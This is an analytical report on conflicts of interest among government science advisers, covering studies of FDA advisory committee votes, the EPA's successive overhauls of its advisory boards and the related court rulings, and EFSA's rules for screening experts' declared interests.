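- For ties to the sponsor it was 0.74 (0.39 to 1.39). Only 11 meetings contributed to this figure, and the interval is wide enough to allow a sizeable bias in either direction.

The team also ran a simulation that replaced each conflicted member's vote with that of a randomly chosen colleague without a conflict. Across 100,000 runs, members with competitor ties cast an average of about 29.5 votes for the drugs, and rarely more than 34.5, compared with the 36 they actually cast. Simulated and actual votes did not differ significantly for members with sponsor ties or for conflicted members in general.

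The competitor result is odd, because an adviser who owns shares in a rival company should want the new drug to fail if money is the motive. The FDA replied that Lurie's own figures showed advisers tending to vote against their financial interests. It then paid Eastern Research Group, a consulting firm, to repeat the analysis on more data. In *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009) combined Lurie's records with their own to cover 310 product meetings from 2001 to early 2008, including meetings on medical devices and biological products. Their results for individual voters were in the same direction as Lurie's, and they found no evidence that having a financial interest made advisers more likely to vote in its favour.

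This answers a narrower question than the one Lurie had raised. He and his colleagues suggested that a tie to any drug company might signal a favourable attitude to the industry. If so, a panel full of industry consultants would vote to approve more drugs than a panel without them, even if the FDA is right that advisers don't vote for their own profit. The commissioned study also included 695 disclosed conflicts involving competitors but only 212 involving the sponsor, so a bias among the sponsor's own consultants would have been harder to detect.

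Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, looked for that bias in a larger set of votes. Her data cover 1,379 members of drug panels, who cast 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members who had no financial ties, those with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not differ clearly from members with none (odds ratio 1.16, p = 0.48). The effect was largest for members who served on an advisory board (a group of outside experts who advise a company) for the sponsor alone, with odds 4.97 times those of members with no ties.

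For a member who would otherwise be equally likely to vote either way, multiplying the odds by 1.49 raises the probability of a favourable vote from 50 to about 60 percent, and multiplying them by 4.97 raises it to about 83 percent. The author, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, gave similar figures in a talk reported by the healthcare news outlet AJMC. She said that a tie to the sponsor raised the probability by about 10 percentage points, and that it rose from 50 to 85 percent for members who advised the sponsor or had a financial or ownership stake in it.

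The advisory-board estimate probably depends on few people. Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016), a press release about the study, reports that the median share of members with a conflict was about 13 percent. Its list of the most common conflicts, each at least 7 percent of the total, omits advisory-board work, though some of this work may have been counted as consulting. Members who owned part of the sponsor or were paid to speak for it also tended to vote more favourably, but those who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members without ties.

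Pham-Kanter found no detectable bias among members with ties to competitors, the group in which Lurie's team had found it. Her 15 years of data include Lurie's four, and his competitor result came from only 18 contested meetings, so it may not have persisted in a larger sample. Her sponsor result is more consistent with his, because a rise from 50 to 60 percent is a relative risk of 1.2, well inside his wide confidence interval.

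Pham-Kanter told Relias Media, a medical publisher, that advisers with several clients may be less biased because they depend less on any one client, or because they already had more expertise or scepticism. She also saw a risk in treating the pattern as a rule, because a biased adviser could take on more clients to appear less biased.

If she is right about which ties matter, the $50,000 ceiling in the FDA's 2008 guidance was a poor way to screen advisers, because someone with several modest consulting contracts could exceed it while someone with a single contract from the sponsor stayed below it.

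### Appearance issues and the overall evidence

These studies relied mainly on financial conflicts that the FDA disclosed. *Association of Appearance of Conflicts of Interest With Voting Behavior* (Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues, 2017) examined appearance authorizations, which the agency does not publish. Lurie, by then an associate commissioner of the FDA, was a co-author. The paper covered 201 authorizations for meetings between 2008 and 2014 and found no association with how members voted.

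Lurie, who later moved to CSPI, acknowledged in testimony to the FDA that the study had limited power to detect a difference (CSPI 2024). Even if all 201 members had voted on evenly contested questions, chance could move their approval rate by about seven percentage points in either direction. The study could easily have missed a bias of five points, and might have missed one as large as Pham-Kanter's figure for sponsor ties.

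Unlike Pham-Kanter, Cooper and Golec (2019) found little significant evidence that members vote in their financial interests. Their paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, reports stronger evidence that members' expertise and links to advocacy groups affect their votes.

*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a systematic review in Value in Health, covers 18 peer-reviewed studies published between 2006 and 2022. It describes the evidence on members' votes as mixed, but it found a consistent association for members of the public who testify at meetings. The studies are not all independent, because several groups of researchers used records from the same panels. The mixed evidence could reflect a real pattern in which having ties only to the sponsor matters and other ties mostly don't. Studies that put all ties in one category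 would tend to miss this pattern.

Even a real bias would rarely change the result of a vote. A typical drug panel in Lurie's sample had about 13 advisers. If two of them had a tie only to the sponsor, and each was 10 percentage points more likely to vote in its favor, they would add 0.2 votes on average. That would change the result only if the panel was almost evenly divided, as the 2005 painkiller panel was. Almost a third of that panel's members had ties.

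Lurie's team thought even a 10 percent difference was unacceptable, noting that courts dismiss jurors merely for reading newspaper coverage of a trial. The comparison is fair when it comes to public confidence, but the FDA may not be able to find another specialist in a rare disease, whereas a court can usually replace a juror.

### Why the votes are hard to interpret

Companies choose their advisers and have good reason to pick specialists who already think well of their drugs. A member of a sponsor's advisory board might have voted for the drug even if she had never taken the company's money. She might also know the drug better than anyone else on the panel. Or working with the company may have persuaded her. Comparing members with and without ties at a single point in time can't distinguish these possibilities. Following the same advisers before and after they start working for a company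 would help, though their opinions of the company may change at the same time as their contracts.

Screening is a second difficulty, because members whom the FDA excludes cast no votes. Lurie's team counted 22 recusals and found a reason in the transcript for only four. One of the four had led a related clinical trial, and another had invented a competing product. At the time, the FDA also automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company. The studies therefore cover only ties that the agency considered tolerable. Finding no bias among these members might mean that financial ties are harmless, or that the FDA had already removed the people whose ties were harmful, but neither explanation would justify ending the screening.

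Comparing members of the same panel can also miss influence that spreads through discussion. If a consultant for the sponsor persuades three colleagues without ties, all four vote for the drug, and the gap between members with and without ties shrinks. Lurie's team looked for this effect by testing whether panels with a higher share of conflicted members voted more favourably. They found no relationship, but they had only 76 meetings.

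Researchers can show that members with industry ties vote for drugs more often, but not that they are wrong more often, because there is no independent way to tell which votes were correct. If members without ties are too cautious, members with ties might be closer to the right answer.

The FDA's own decisions can't serve as the standard for whether advisers voted correctly, because the agency reads the panel's advice before it decides. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, also found that when the FDA and its advisers disagreed, the FDA was more often the one favouring approval. Treating its decisions as correct could therefore overstate how well the panel members who favoured approval had judged.

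Later evidence of harm doesn't always settle the matter either. David Graham, a scientist and whistleblower at the FDA, had estimated that Vioxx caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. A panel member could accept that estimate and still vote to let Vioxx return with a severe warning, for patients who got no relief from anything else. Another could vote against its return because they thought doctors would ignore the warning. They would disagree about how to weigh risks and benefits, and about how doctors behave, as much as about the data.

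### Did conflicts fall after 2007?

Disclosed conflicts on FDA panels have become much less common since Congress capped the agency's waivers in 2007. Advisers in Lurie's sample disclosed a conflict in 23 percent of their appearances at meetings on specific products. GAO found that the FDA granted waivers for 2 percent of invitations to non-opioid drug panels from 2018 to 2024. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first counts disclosures and the second counts waivers, but the difference is very large. According to the 2026 review, several studies also suggest a decline after the 2007 law.

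*Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025) covers two panels from 2000 to 2024. One advises the FDA on whether to approve vaccines, and the other, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive them and when. The table gives the average share of members at a voting meeting who had a reported conflict, and the share who were recused.

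| Period | CDC panel, conflicts | CDC panel, recusals | FDA panel, conflicts | FDA panel, recusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | 27.8% | 0.3% | 9.1% | no data |
| 2008–2015 | 13.1% | 0.9% | below 1% | 5.5% (from late 2012) |
| 2016–2024 | 6.2% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 8.1% |

The CDC panel's annual figure fell from 42.8 percent in 2000 to 5.0 percent at the end of the period. The FDA panel's figure started at 11.1 percent, rose as high as 27 percent in the early 2000s, and has stayed below 4 percent since 2010, with ten years at zero. It fluctuated so much that its long-term trend is not statistically significant.

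The authors suggest that the 2007 law and greater scrutiny may have contributed to the decline. The law's timing fits the decline on the FDA panel. But its cap applied only to the FDA, and conflicts on the CDC panel also fell by more than half between the first two periods, so something else must have caused the decline there.

The study counted FDA conflicts from waivers, which leaves out anyone the agency recused, so some members of the FDA panel could have had ties to vaccine makers even when the figure was zero. Since 2016, recusals on that panel have been about four times as common as waivers. Some of the decline could therefore reflect the FDA excluding people it would once have allowed to take part, though nobody can say how much without recusal figures from before late 2012. For the CDC panel, the study used members' own disclosures, which may include past relationships and ties that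 the agency didn't consider conflicts. The difference in sources alone would make the CDC panel look worse.

The kind of conflict changed too. Since 2016, less than 1 percent of members on either panel have had ties that bring them personal income, such as consulting fees, shares and royalties. Most of the remaining conflicts on the CDC panel involved research funding. These figures don't include advisers' work for advocacy groups that drug companies support, which is the subject of Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*.

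The CDC panel was accused of bias even though its members' conflicts of interest had become less common. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said at his confirmation hearing that 97 percent of its members had conflicts (CIDRAP, *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers*). Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie trace the figure to a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine. In June 2025 Kennedy announced that he was removing all the panel's members to restore public trust (AJMC). He replaced the 17 members with his own appointees (RAPS, 2025).

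The study appeared two months later. At the 2016 to 2024 rate of 6.2 percent, a meeting with the usual 14 or so voters would have averaged fewer than one member with a reported conflict. The panel's rules also barred any such member from discussing or voting on a product in which the conflict was current.

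## Who may sit on the EPA's Science Advisory Board, and who decides?

The EPA Administrator, who heads the agency, appoints the members of the Science Advisory Board and can dismiss them at any time. Two administrations in a row, in 2021 and 2025, dismissed the entire board along with the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. Neither cited members' shares or consulting work as the reason. The financial rules that members must follow hardly limit whom the Administrator may appoint.

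### What Congress requires of members

The U.S. Code sets one qualification for board members, who must be "qualified by education, training, and experience" to evaluate the scientific information that comes before the board. Congress reserved no seats for particular disciplines or sectors and wrote no conflict-of-interest rule into the law, so members' finances fall under the criminal statute and the general ethics regulations. When the EPA sends a proposed standard or regulation to another federal agency for formal review, it must also make the proposal available to the board, which may comment on its scientific basis.

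Congress was a little more specific about the clean-air committee. Its seven members must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and a representative of state air pollution agencies, but anyone may fill the other seats. The committee reviews the national air quality standards every five years. If the EPA proposes a standard that differs from the committee's advice in any important respect, it must explain why. In *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020), Judge Tatel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., remarked that such panels may be advisory in name, but the EPA often must consult them.

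The panel that advises the EPA on pesticides has stricter rules. The Administrator must pick its seven members from a list of twelve people, six nominated by the National Institutes of Health and six by the National Science Foundation. This makes it harder for an Administrator to fill the panel with friendly members. The board and the clean-air committee have no such safeguard.

The General Services Administration, which writes government-wide rules for advisory panels, leaves most appointments to agency heads. Under its regulations, members serve "at the pleasure of" the official who appoints them, and that official alone decides the length of their terms. *Young v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2021), a lawsuit by a dismissed board member, noted that the EPA had usually appointed members for two or three years and often reappointed them.

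Industry has an explicit place on a third panel, the Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals. The committee, which Congress created in 2016 when it amended the Toxic Substances Control Act, reviews the EPA's assessments of chemical risks. EPA (2026) describes the law as requiring experts from government, labor, public health, public interest groups, animal protection and industry. The law does not set the number of industry seats. According to TSCAblog, the agency's selection criteria call for whatever mix of backgrounds the Administrator "determines to be advisable".

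### How the EPA screens candidates

The EPA invites nominations from the public, including companies, advocacy groups and state governments, and usually receives many more nominees than it needs. In 2021 it chose 47 members of the Science Advisory Board from 352 nominees and seven members of the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee from 100.

Judge Denise Cote of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York described a two-stage screening process in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020). Candidates first filed financial disclosure forms, and ethics officials checked them against federal law. Once a member was appointed, officials reviewed each activity the member took part in for financial conflicts and appearance issues. A member whose own research came up for discussion had to withdraw, and the public minutes recorded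 the recusal.

A job with a regulated company doesn't usually keep a scientist off the board, because the Office of Government Ethics exempts many conflicts arising from a panel member's job. The exemption covers matters that affect a whole class of organisations, as long as they affect the member's employer only as part of that class. In the office's example, a chemist at a drug company that is developing an AIDS vaccine may help write standards for all AIDS vaccine trials. But a university employee may not sit on a panel that evaluates that university's performance under a government grant.

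The exemption matters more at the EPA than at the FDA, because the board mostly reviews rules for whole industries. It treats company scientists and grant-funded academics much the same, letting both advise on general questions but not on their employer's own case. It covers only interests that come from the job, so a chemist who owns shares in her employer would need another exemption or a waiver for the shares. The exemption would be hard to apply to a chemical with only two or three manufacturers, because a rule on it could affect each of them quite differently from the rest of the industry.

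### The 2017 ban on grant holders

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, the first Administrator under President Trump, broke with this even treatment by barring scientists with current EPA grants from all 22 of the agency's advisory panels. The ban covered anyone who led or co-led a funded project or would otherwise benefit substantially and directly from a grant. EPA's *Administrator Pruitt Issues Directive to Ensure Independence, Geographic Diversity & Integrity* (2017) also announced that he wanted more state, tribal and local officials on the panels, more members from underrepresented states, and regular turnover.

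Pruitt argued that scientists can't independently advise an agency that pays for their research. By the EPA's count, members of three panels had received more than $77 million in grants over three years while serving. In a memorandum issued with the directive, he wrote that such funding could create the "appearance or reality" of interference with a member's objectivity.

The argument is worth considering because a professor who hopes to renew a grant may hesitate to criticize the agency's work, just as a consultant may hesitate to offend a client. Congress addressed the same kind of danger in the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which tells agencies to protect panels from the influence of the officials who appoint them. But the $77 million is a poor measure of how much any member stood to gain personally, because research grants also pay for staff and equipment.

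Earlier officials had reached the opposite conclusion. In 2005, the White House budget office advised agencies that a scientist who wins a grant through peer-reviewed competition can generally give independent advice on other projects. The EPA repeated this advice in its peer review handbook. In 2013, the EPA's inspector general reported that the agency did not generally treat a research grant as a financial conflict.

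Pruitt also left two large gaps. The first was an exemption for state, tribal and local agencies, some of which depended heavily on EPA funding. The New Republic reported that Michael Honeycutt, his choice to chair the board, worked for a Texas agency that received $48.5 million a year from the federal government, much of it from the EPA. James Boylan, whom he chose for the clean-air committee, worked for a Georgia department that got a third of its funding from the EPA. State officials still have a conflict of interest, but there may have been a practical reason to tolerate it, since Congress requires a state representative on the clean-air committee and applying the grant ban to state agencies would have made that seat hard to fill.

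The second gap was that Pruitt set no matching bar on employees of the companies that the EPA regulates, although they too depend on an organisation with a stake in the agency's decisions. They still had to meet the ordinary conflict rules, but so did the academics he removed. In *EPA's Scott Pruitt Attacks Scientific Integrity, Puts American Families' Health in Danger* (2017), the Environmental Defense Fund accused him of replacing highly qualified members with people who had direct financial ties to regulated industries.

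Peter Adams, a chemical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was one of the scientists who lost their places. He was serving on a panel about particulate matter (fine airborne particles such as soot) when the EPA told him in March 2018 to choose between the panel and his grant. He kept the grant, and the agency ended his service.

### The courts reject the ban

Three groups of challengers sued, and all of them lost at first, according to *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) by the Emmett Clinic, a Harvard legal clinic that filed briefs in the cases. Trial judges in Washington and Massachusetts held that the law left the matter to the agency's discretion and that, even if it didn't, Pruitt had acted reasonably. A New York judge found that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had no standing to sue. The first two groups appealed, and the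 council refiled its case.

The challengers had to show first that a court could review the directive, and then that the directive was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual test under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, an agency changing its policy must give a reasoned explanation and consider the important aspects of the problem. It doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one.

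The council won in New York on 10 February 2020, after showing that some of its own members had lost their places because of the ban. Judge Cote held that the ban was arbitrary and capricious. In *Big UCS Win! Court Questions EPA Limits on Science Advisory Committees*, an account from another plaintiff, the Union of Concerned Scientists, Halpern (2020) summarised her ruling as a finding that the EPA had failed to justify the ban.

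Six weeks later the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, revived the case brought by the scientists' union. The EPA had argued that the Federal Advisory Committee Act gave judges no usable standard. Judge William Kayatta disagreed, writing that fairness, balance and influence "are not foreign to courts", as quoted by Courthouse News. He held that the Act requires agency heads at least to consider how new limits on membership would affect balance and influence. The court sent the question of whether the directive had made the panels unbalanced back to the trial judge.

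The D.C. Circuit, which ruled on 21 April 2020, pointed to a General Services Administration regulation rather than relying on the requirement of balance. Under that regulation, agency heads "must" make sure that members' interests are reviewed under federal ethics rules, which gave the court a standard to apply. The ethics rules allowed grant holders to serve if they kept to topics of broad applicability, and the EPA had followed that approach for years. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Rejects Trump Reforms of EPA Science Advisory Committees* reports that the judges unanimously found the directive arbitrary and capricious.

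The EPA announced in June 2020 that it would not appeal the New York ruling and would instead consider grants case by case when making appointments. It maintained that the courts had struck down only a blanket ban and that it could still regulate grant holders' service.

The challengers could attack Pruitt's policy because he had put it in writing, given reasons for it and applied it to a whole class of scientists. The rulings gave no grant holder a right to a seat, so an Administrator could exclude many of the same scientists without announcing a ban, by choosing other people. Those scientists would find it much harder to prove why they were excluded. They could argue that the resulting panel was unbalanced, but not every court will consider that argument.

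### The dismissals of 2021

President Biden's Administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed every member of the board and the clean-air committee on 31 March 2021, twenty days after taking office. He wrote that he needed to "reverse deficiencies" from the previous administration and named three: the 2017 ban on grant holders, the abolition of panels that had helped the clean-air committee review air pollution science, and failures, described in a 2019 GAO report, to follow the normal appointment process.

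These criticisms concerned how the EPA had chosen its advisers. The agency didn't claim that any particular member was unqualified or had done poor work, and a spokesman said dismissed members could apply again. Regan could have filled vacancies as terms ended, which would have corrected the process more slowly but kept some members in place. Removing everyone at once let him choose both panels himself.

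People disagree about how unusual Regan's dismissals were. S. Stanley Young, the dismissed statistician who sued, called them unprecedented and argued that under Presidents Bush, Obama and Trump the EPA had rarely removed anyone early, apart from the grant holders. The law firm Foley Hoag regards them as undoing wholesale replacements by the first Trump administration. Some of the disagreement may be about wording, because an Administrator can change most of a panel without firing anyone, by declining to renew some members and adding a rule that forces others out.

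Young had worked for the drug companies Eli Lilly and GlaxoSmithKline. He had also co-written a study of air pollution in California that concluded the data didn't support a causal link to acute deaths. He applied unsuccessfully to both new panels. His complaint made two main arguments, both based on the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

He first argued that neither panel was fairly balanced, because none of the 54 new members came from a regulated industry. Air quality standards cost companies billions of dollars a year. Congress also told the clean-air committee to advise on the economic and energy effects of meeting the standards, so its six professors and one state official might lack relevant knowledge. The EPA's own handbook directed staff to consider a cross-section of the people directly affected when choosing members.

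Former board members and scientific groups reject that idea of balance. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Scott Pruitt Deals Yet Another Blow to Independent Science Advice* points out that the board's 2017 charter defined balance as the range of expertise needed to assess the science. Thomas Burke, a former board member and former senior EPA official, told Reilly (2025), in *Chemical giant, climate skeptics vie for seats on EPA science panel*, that the board "is not a stakeholder advisory group". On this view, a company can send the EPA its data and objections like anyone else, and it doesn't need a vote on what the science shows.

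The Act can support either reading, since Congress asked for panels to be balanced in both their "points of view" and the functions they perform. A toxicologist from a chemical company might bring a useful point of view on how factories handle a solvent, but it is harder to see why her employer's interest should count as a point of view on how toxic the solvent is.

Young's second argument was that EPA grants compromised the new members. His complaint gave the total value of the EPA grants on which each member had been a principal investigator. Elizabeth Sheppard, who chaired the clean-air committee, had the largest total, about $60 million, and two others on her committee had more than $29 million each. These are totals for research projects, and they don't show what each scientist was paid or whether the money was still coming in. The complaint gave a total for only 15 of the board's 47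 members.

Like Pruitt in 2017, Young treated money from the EPA as a threat to independence and a job with a regulated company as a source of legitimate perspective. Many of his opponents assume the reverse. The ethics office's exemption favours neither view, because it depends only on whether the matter affects the member's employer differently from similar organisations.

By the time the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided *Young v. U.S. EPA* in 2022, the plaintiffs were also claiming that Regan had denied them a fair opportunity to compete for seats. The case did not unseat the new panels. The clean-air committee later recommended a tighter limit on fine particles, which the EPA adopted in 2024, and the Biden administration's appointees served until the next change of president.

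### January 2025 and a year of empty seats

In January 2025, days after President Trump returned to office, members of both panels learned by email that the EPA was "resetting" the panels' membership. James Payne, the acting Administrator, told them the agency wanted advice "consistent with its legal obligations". A press officer said the move was meant to reverse the previous administration's "politicization" of the panels, according to Michigan Public's *Why members of two of EPA's influential science advisory committees*. Barbara Turpin, an air pollution expert who lost her place on the clean-air committee, said she was disappointed but not surprised.

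Regan had filled both panels within about four months. This time the EPA took more than a year, and Reilly reported that no recent administration had left the whole board vacant for so long. The dismissals stopped the clean-air committee as it was starting work on the ozone standard. A panel with no members can't object to a proposed rule, so an Administrator who expects unwelcome advice may be better off leaving the panel empty than choosing its members carefully.

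The board doesn't always side with the administration that chose its members. During Trump's first term, it strongly criticized the science behind several of the administration's attempts to loosen regulations, even though Pruitt had brought in more members from industry and state agencies. His successor, Andrew Wheeler, then took away ordinary members' say in which proposed rules the board would examine. Some members saw this as retaliation. It also shows that an Administrator who can't predict how the members will judge a rule may still be able to keep them from reviewing it.

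Reilly obtained records of nominations to the new board. A lobbyist for Chemours, a chemical company in litigation over the long-lasting pollutants known as "forever chemicals", nominated four of the company's employees. The CO2 Coalition, which plays down the effects of carbon dioxide on the climate, nominated 15 people. An adviser to People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, which wants to end animal testing, recommended researchers from Dow Chemical and the farm chemicals company Corteva. Five candidates worked for Indiana's environmental agency. The agency's head, who had been a senior EPA official in Trump's first term, confirmed that their nominations were coordinated.

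A company may properly nominate its own employees, and the 165 candidates also included dozens of university researchers. But the earlier board had assessed the EPA's drinking water standards for forever chemicals, so Chemours had an interest in who would do such work in the future.

### The new panels of 2026

Lee Zeldin, the current Administrator, filled the clean-air committee on 9 March 2026. Reilly and Guillén (2026) reported in *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* that he chose no academic researchers, who usually make up most of the committee, although many had been nominated. His choices included two industry representatives, a member of a group that disputes mainstream climate science, and the consultant who had led a bitterly contested review of the soot standards in Trump's first term. The committee is likely to advise on lead, ozone and nitrogen oxides.

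The 37-member board followed on 17 April. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026) counts 21 members from academia and five from industry. Two of the five work for Chemours. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Science Advisory Board* (2026) lists the other three as working for Dow, Corteva and ExxonMobil. The remaining 11 members come from state agencies, public water and sewage utilities, and consulting or other private firms.

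Zeldin said that the board would give "rigorous, independent, evidence-based" advice. The EPA pointed out that it had asked the public for nominations and renewed the board's charter, much as the last administration had. Guillén (2026), in *Zeldin rebuilds Science Advisory Board*, highlighted the Chemours employees and a prominent critic of mainstream climate science.

Industry membership is a greater concern on the clean-air committee than on the board. Academics still hold a clear majority on the board, and its five industry members out of 37 would need support from many others to win a vote. The clean-air committee has only seven seats, so its two industry representatives make up more than a quarter of it, and it has no academic researcher to check their reading of the evidence. The committee also has more influence than the board, because the EPA must explain any departure from the committee's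 advice on air quality standards.

### Industry on the chemicals committee

The argument over industry members is different for the chemicals committee, because the EPA can cite the law in favour of including them. The first committee had 18 members from universities, government and industry. The American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's main trade association, wanted more of them to come from chemical companies, according to *Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals Takes Shape at EPA*.

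Environmental Protection Network's *EPN and UCS Comments on SACC Nominations* (2026), a submission by a group of former EPA staff and the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued in April against seating people as industry "representatives". They gave reasons why the usual remedies would fail:

- Recusal doesn't work well when a panel reviews methods that the EPA uses for many chemicals. A company scientist could stay out of the discussion of her employer's solvent but help to decide, in a review of another one, how the agency should treat uncertain test results.
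- Disclosure tells the public about a member's incentives without weakening them.
- Adding members from public interest groups doesn't cancel out the industry members, because a scientific review shouldn't be a negotiation between interests in the first place.

The point about recusal is the strongest, and it also applies to the board. Conflict rules match a person's interest to a particular decision, but a company may benefit most when a panel backs a general method that helps the company in every later decision. The network also judged that the EPA had enough candidates without disqualifying conflicts to cover all the expertise it needed. If so, the agency can't justify its industry appointments by citing a shortage of experts.

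The legal status of these members is somewhat unclear. According to the network's reading of the committee's charter, some sit as representatives, who are normally exempt from the conflict rules. But under EPA's *Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals Ethics*, every member must take the ethics training for special government employees and file a financial disclosure form, which the agency checks for conflicts.

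On 1 July 2026 the EPA announced a committee of 23 members, eleven of them new. The table compares its members' employers with those of the last two boards. The data for 2021 come from Young's complaint and the data for 2026 from the EPA's lists. The table counts a member who works for both an engineering firm and Columbia University as an academic.

| Panel | Members | Universities | Government and public utilities | Industry | Consultancies and similar | Other groups |
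|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board, 2021 | 47 | 35 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Board, 2026 | 37 | 21 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Chemicals committee, 2026 | 23 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 1 |

Only three members of the chemicals committee work directly for industrial companies: Lyondell Chemical, Apple and Tesla. Nine work for consultancies and similar organisations, more than work for universities, and six of those nine are new. Some consultants work mainly for manufacturers and others for governments, but the published list gives their firms and not their clients. Counting only company employees may therefore understate the industry's presence, though the list alone doesn't show by how much.

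The EPA defended the committee as a balanced mix of people from government, public health, universities and industry, and noted that several members had previously worked for the agency. Six members had, and all six now belong to the consultancy group.

The Environmental Defense Fund's *Trump EPA stacks science panel with chemical industry insiders* (2026) objected most strongly to Michael Dourson, a toxicologist. It accused him of leading firms that took money from tobacco and chemical companies to undermine health protections. In Trump's first term, Dourson had withdrawn as the nominee to run the EPA's toxics office after opposition from both parties. He needed Senate approval for that job, but only the Administrator has to approve members of the chemicals committee.

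The criticism continued in September, when Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, reported that Wisner Baum wanted longer or permanent recusals for EPA officials with ties to the chemical industry. Wisner Baum is a law firm that represents plaintiffs, and it has its own interest in the matter. Like the panel rules, its proposal concerns what people with conflicts may do once they are in place. It would not further limit the Administrator's freedom to appoint them.

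Overhauling the panels may instead hurt Administrators in court. The Foley Hoag lawyer, who thinks judges rely heavily on the clean-air committee's advice, suggests that repeated overhauls could lead judges to doubt the panels' objectivity and defer to them less. An Administrator would then gain less by choosing a friendly panel, but sound scientific advice would also protect the EPA's rules less, even under later administrations that had chosen their advisers well.

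## How does EFSA screen its experts, and why do critics still find industry ties?

EFSA has less freedom to choose panel members than an EPA Administrator, who can appoint almost anyone. It screens candidates with a published table that lists each type of interest and the roles that interest rules out. Most of EFSA's critics object that scientists who take money from food and chemical companies can still pass the screening, rather than accusing EFSA of choosing friends.

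In its current policy on independence, EFSA (2024) defines a conflict as any situation where someone's interests "may compromise or be reasonably perceived as compromising" their capacity to act independently and in the public interest in their work for EFSA. Its management board, which oversees the agency but doesn't write its scientific opinions, adopted the policy on 20 June 2024. EFSA (2025) sets out the details in a decision that has applied since 28 March 2025.

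Taken literally, the definition could exclude almost every scientist who has worked with a company. EFSA points out in the policy that people become experts through the same interests and activities that might create a conflict. It therefore counts most ties only if they overlap with the work of the group the expert would join. Most of its disagreement with critics comes from that choice.

### What experts have to declare

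Experts declare their current interests and those of the past five years at least once a year, and report any change within 45 days. The form has nine categories, including investments, jobs, consultancies, research funding, patents and seats on scientific advisory bodies. Experts must also list the interests of a spouse or registered partner, and any children, grandchildren or parents who depend on them financially.

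For most activities, experts also report what share of their annual income each one provides: nothing, up to 5 percent, 5 to 25 percent, or more than 25 percent. EFSA adds up the shares from the same organisation and uses them to reclassify ties. A seat on a company's advisory board counts as a consultancy if it brings in more than 5 percent of the expert's income, and any consultancy that brings in more than 25 percent counts as employment. If a toxicologist gets 15 percent of her income from consulting for a food company and 12 percent from sitting on its advisory board, EFSA treats her as the company's employee.

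### Which ties rule an expert out

EFSA excludes experts from all its panels and working groups if they are currently employed by, or hold investments in, an industry organisation affected by its work. A dairy company's chemist, for example, can't join the panel on plant health. A single share is enough to exclude an expert, whereas the FDA exempts small shareholdings. EFSA ignores only investments that the expert cannot influence, such as a fund run by a professional manager.

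Under the 2024 policy, EFSA also excludes employees of non-governmental organisations and other lobbying groups, so a campaigner for an environmental group is as ineligible as the dairy chemist. Congress took the opposite approach with the EPA's chemicals committee.

EFSA's bans are less strict for an expert's past ties and for her relatives' ties. An expert who sells her shares can join a panel immediately, because EFSA has no cooling-off period for investments. If her husband works for a food company, EFSA excludes her only when his work overlaps with her group's subject.

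EFSA judges other ties to private organisations against the expert group's mandate, the scientific task or field assigned to it. An expert can't join while she consults for a company, helps to manage it or advises it on matters within the mandate, or for two years after that work ends. Under its screening table, EFSA applies the two-year bar to people who used to work for the food industry, whatever their subject. They can then join a panel but can't chair it until five years have passed.

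EFSA is much less strict about public employers. Teaching, research and advice for a university or public authority don't count as conflicts if the work serves the public interest and the institution gets more than half its budget from public sources. Risk management is an exception, so an official who helps her government decide which pesticides to authorise can't assess the same pesticides for EFSA until two years after she leaves that role. EFSA never counts its own assignments as a conflict.

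EFSA counts company money paid to a university as an expert's interest only if it supports that expert's own research, whereas US law treats all of a university's company contracts as interests of its staff.

### The 25 percent limit on industry research money

EFSA accepts some industry funding for an expert's research in the group's field, up to 25 percent of the total. It calculates the share as follows:

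private money for research in the group's field ÷ all money for research in the group's field

Both sums cover the two years before the declaration. They include grants the expert manages, money her employer receives for research that benefits her, and the equivalent sums for close family members.

EFSA gives an example with €1 million in total funding, of which only the €200,000 for research in the group's field counts. If private sources provided €60,000 of that €200,000, the private share is 30 percent and the expert can't join. She could join if they provided €40,000, or 20 percent, because any share up to and including 25 percent is acceptable. The expert does the calculation herself.

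Leaving out the other €800,000 makes the test stricter for this expert, since €60,000 is only 6 percent of her whole budget. It makes the test more lenient for someone whose industry money pays for research in other fields. Food companies could have provided all of the €800,000 without affecting the result.

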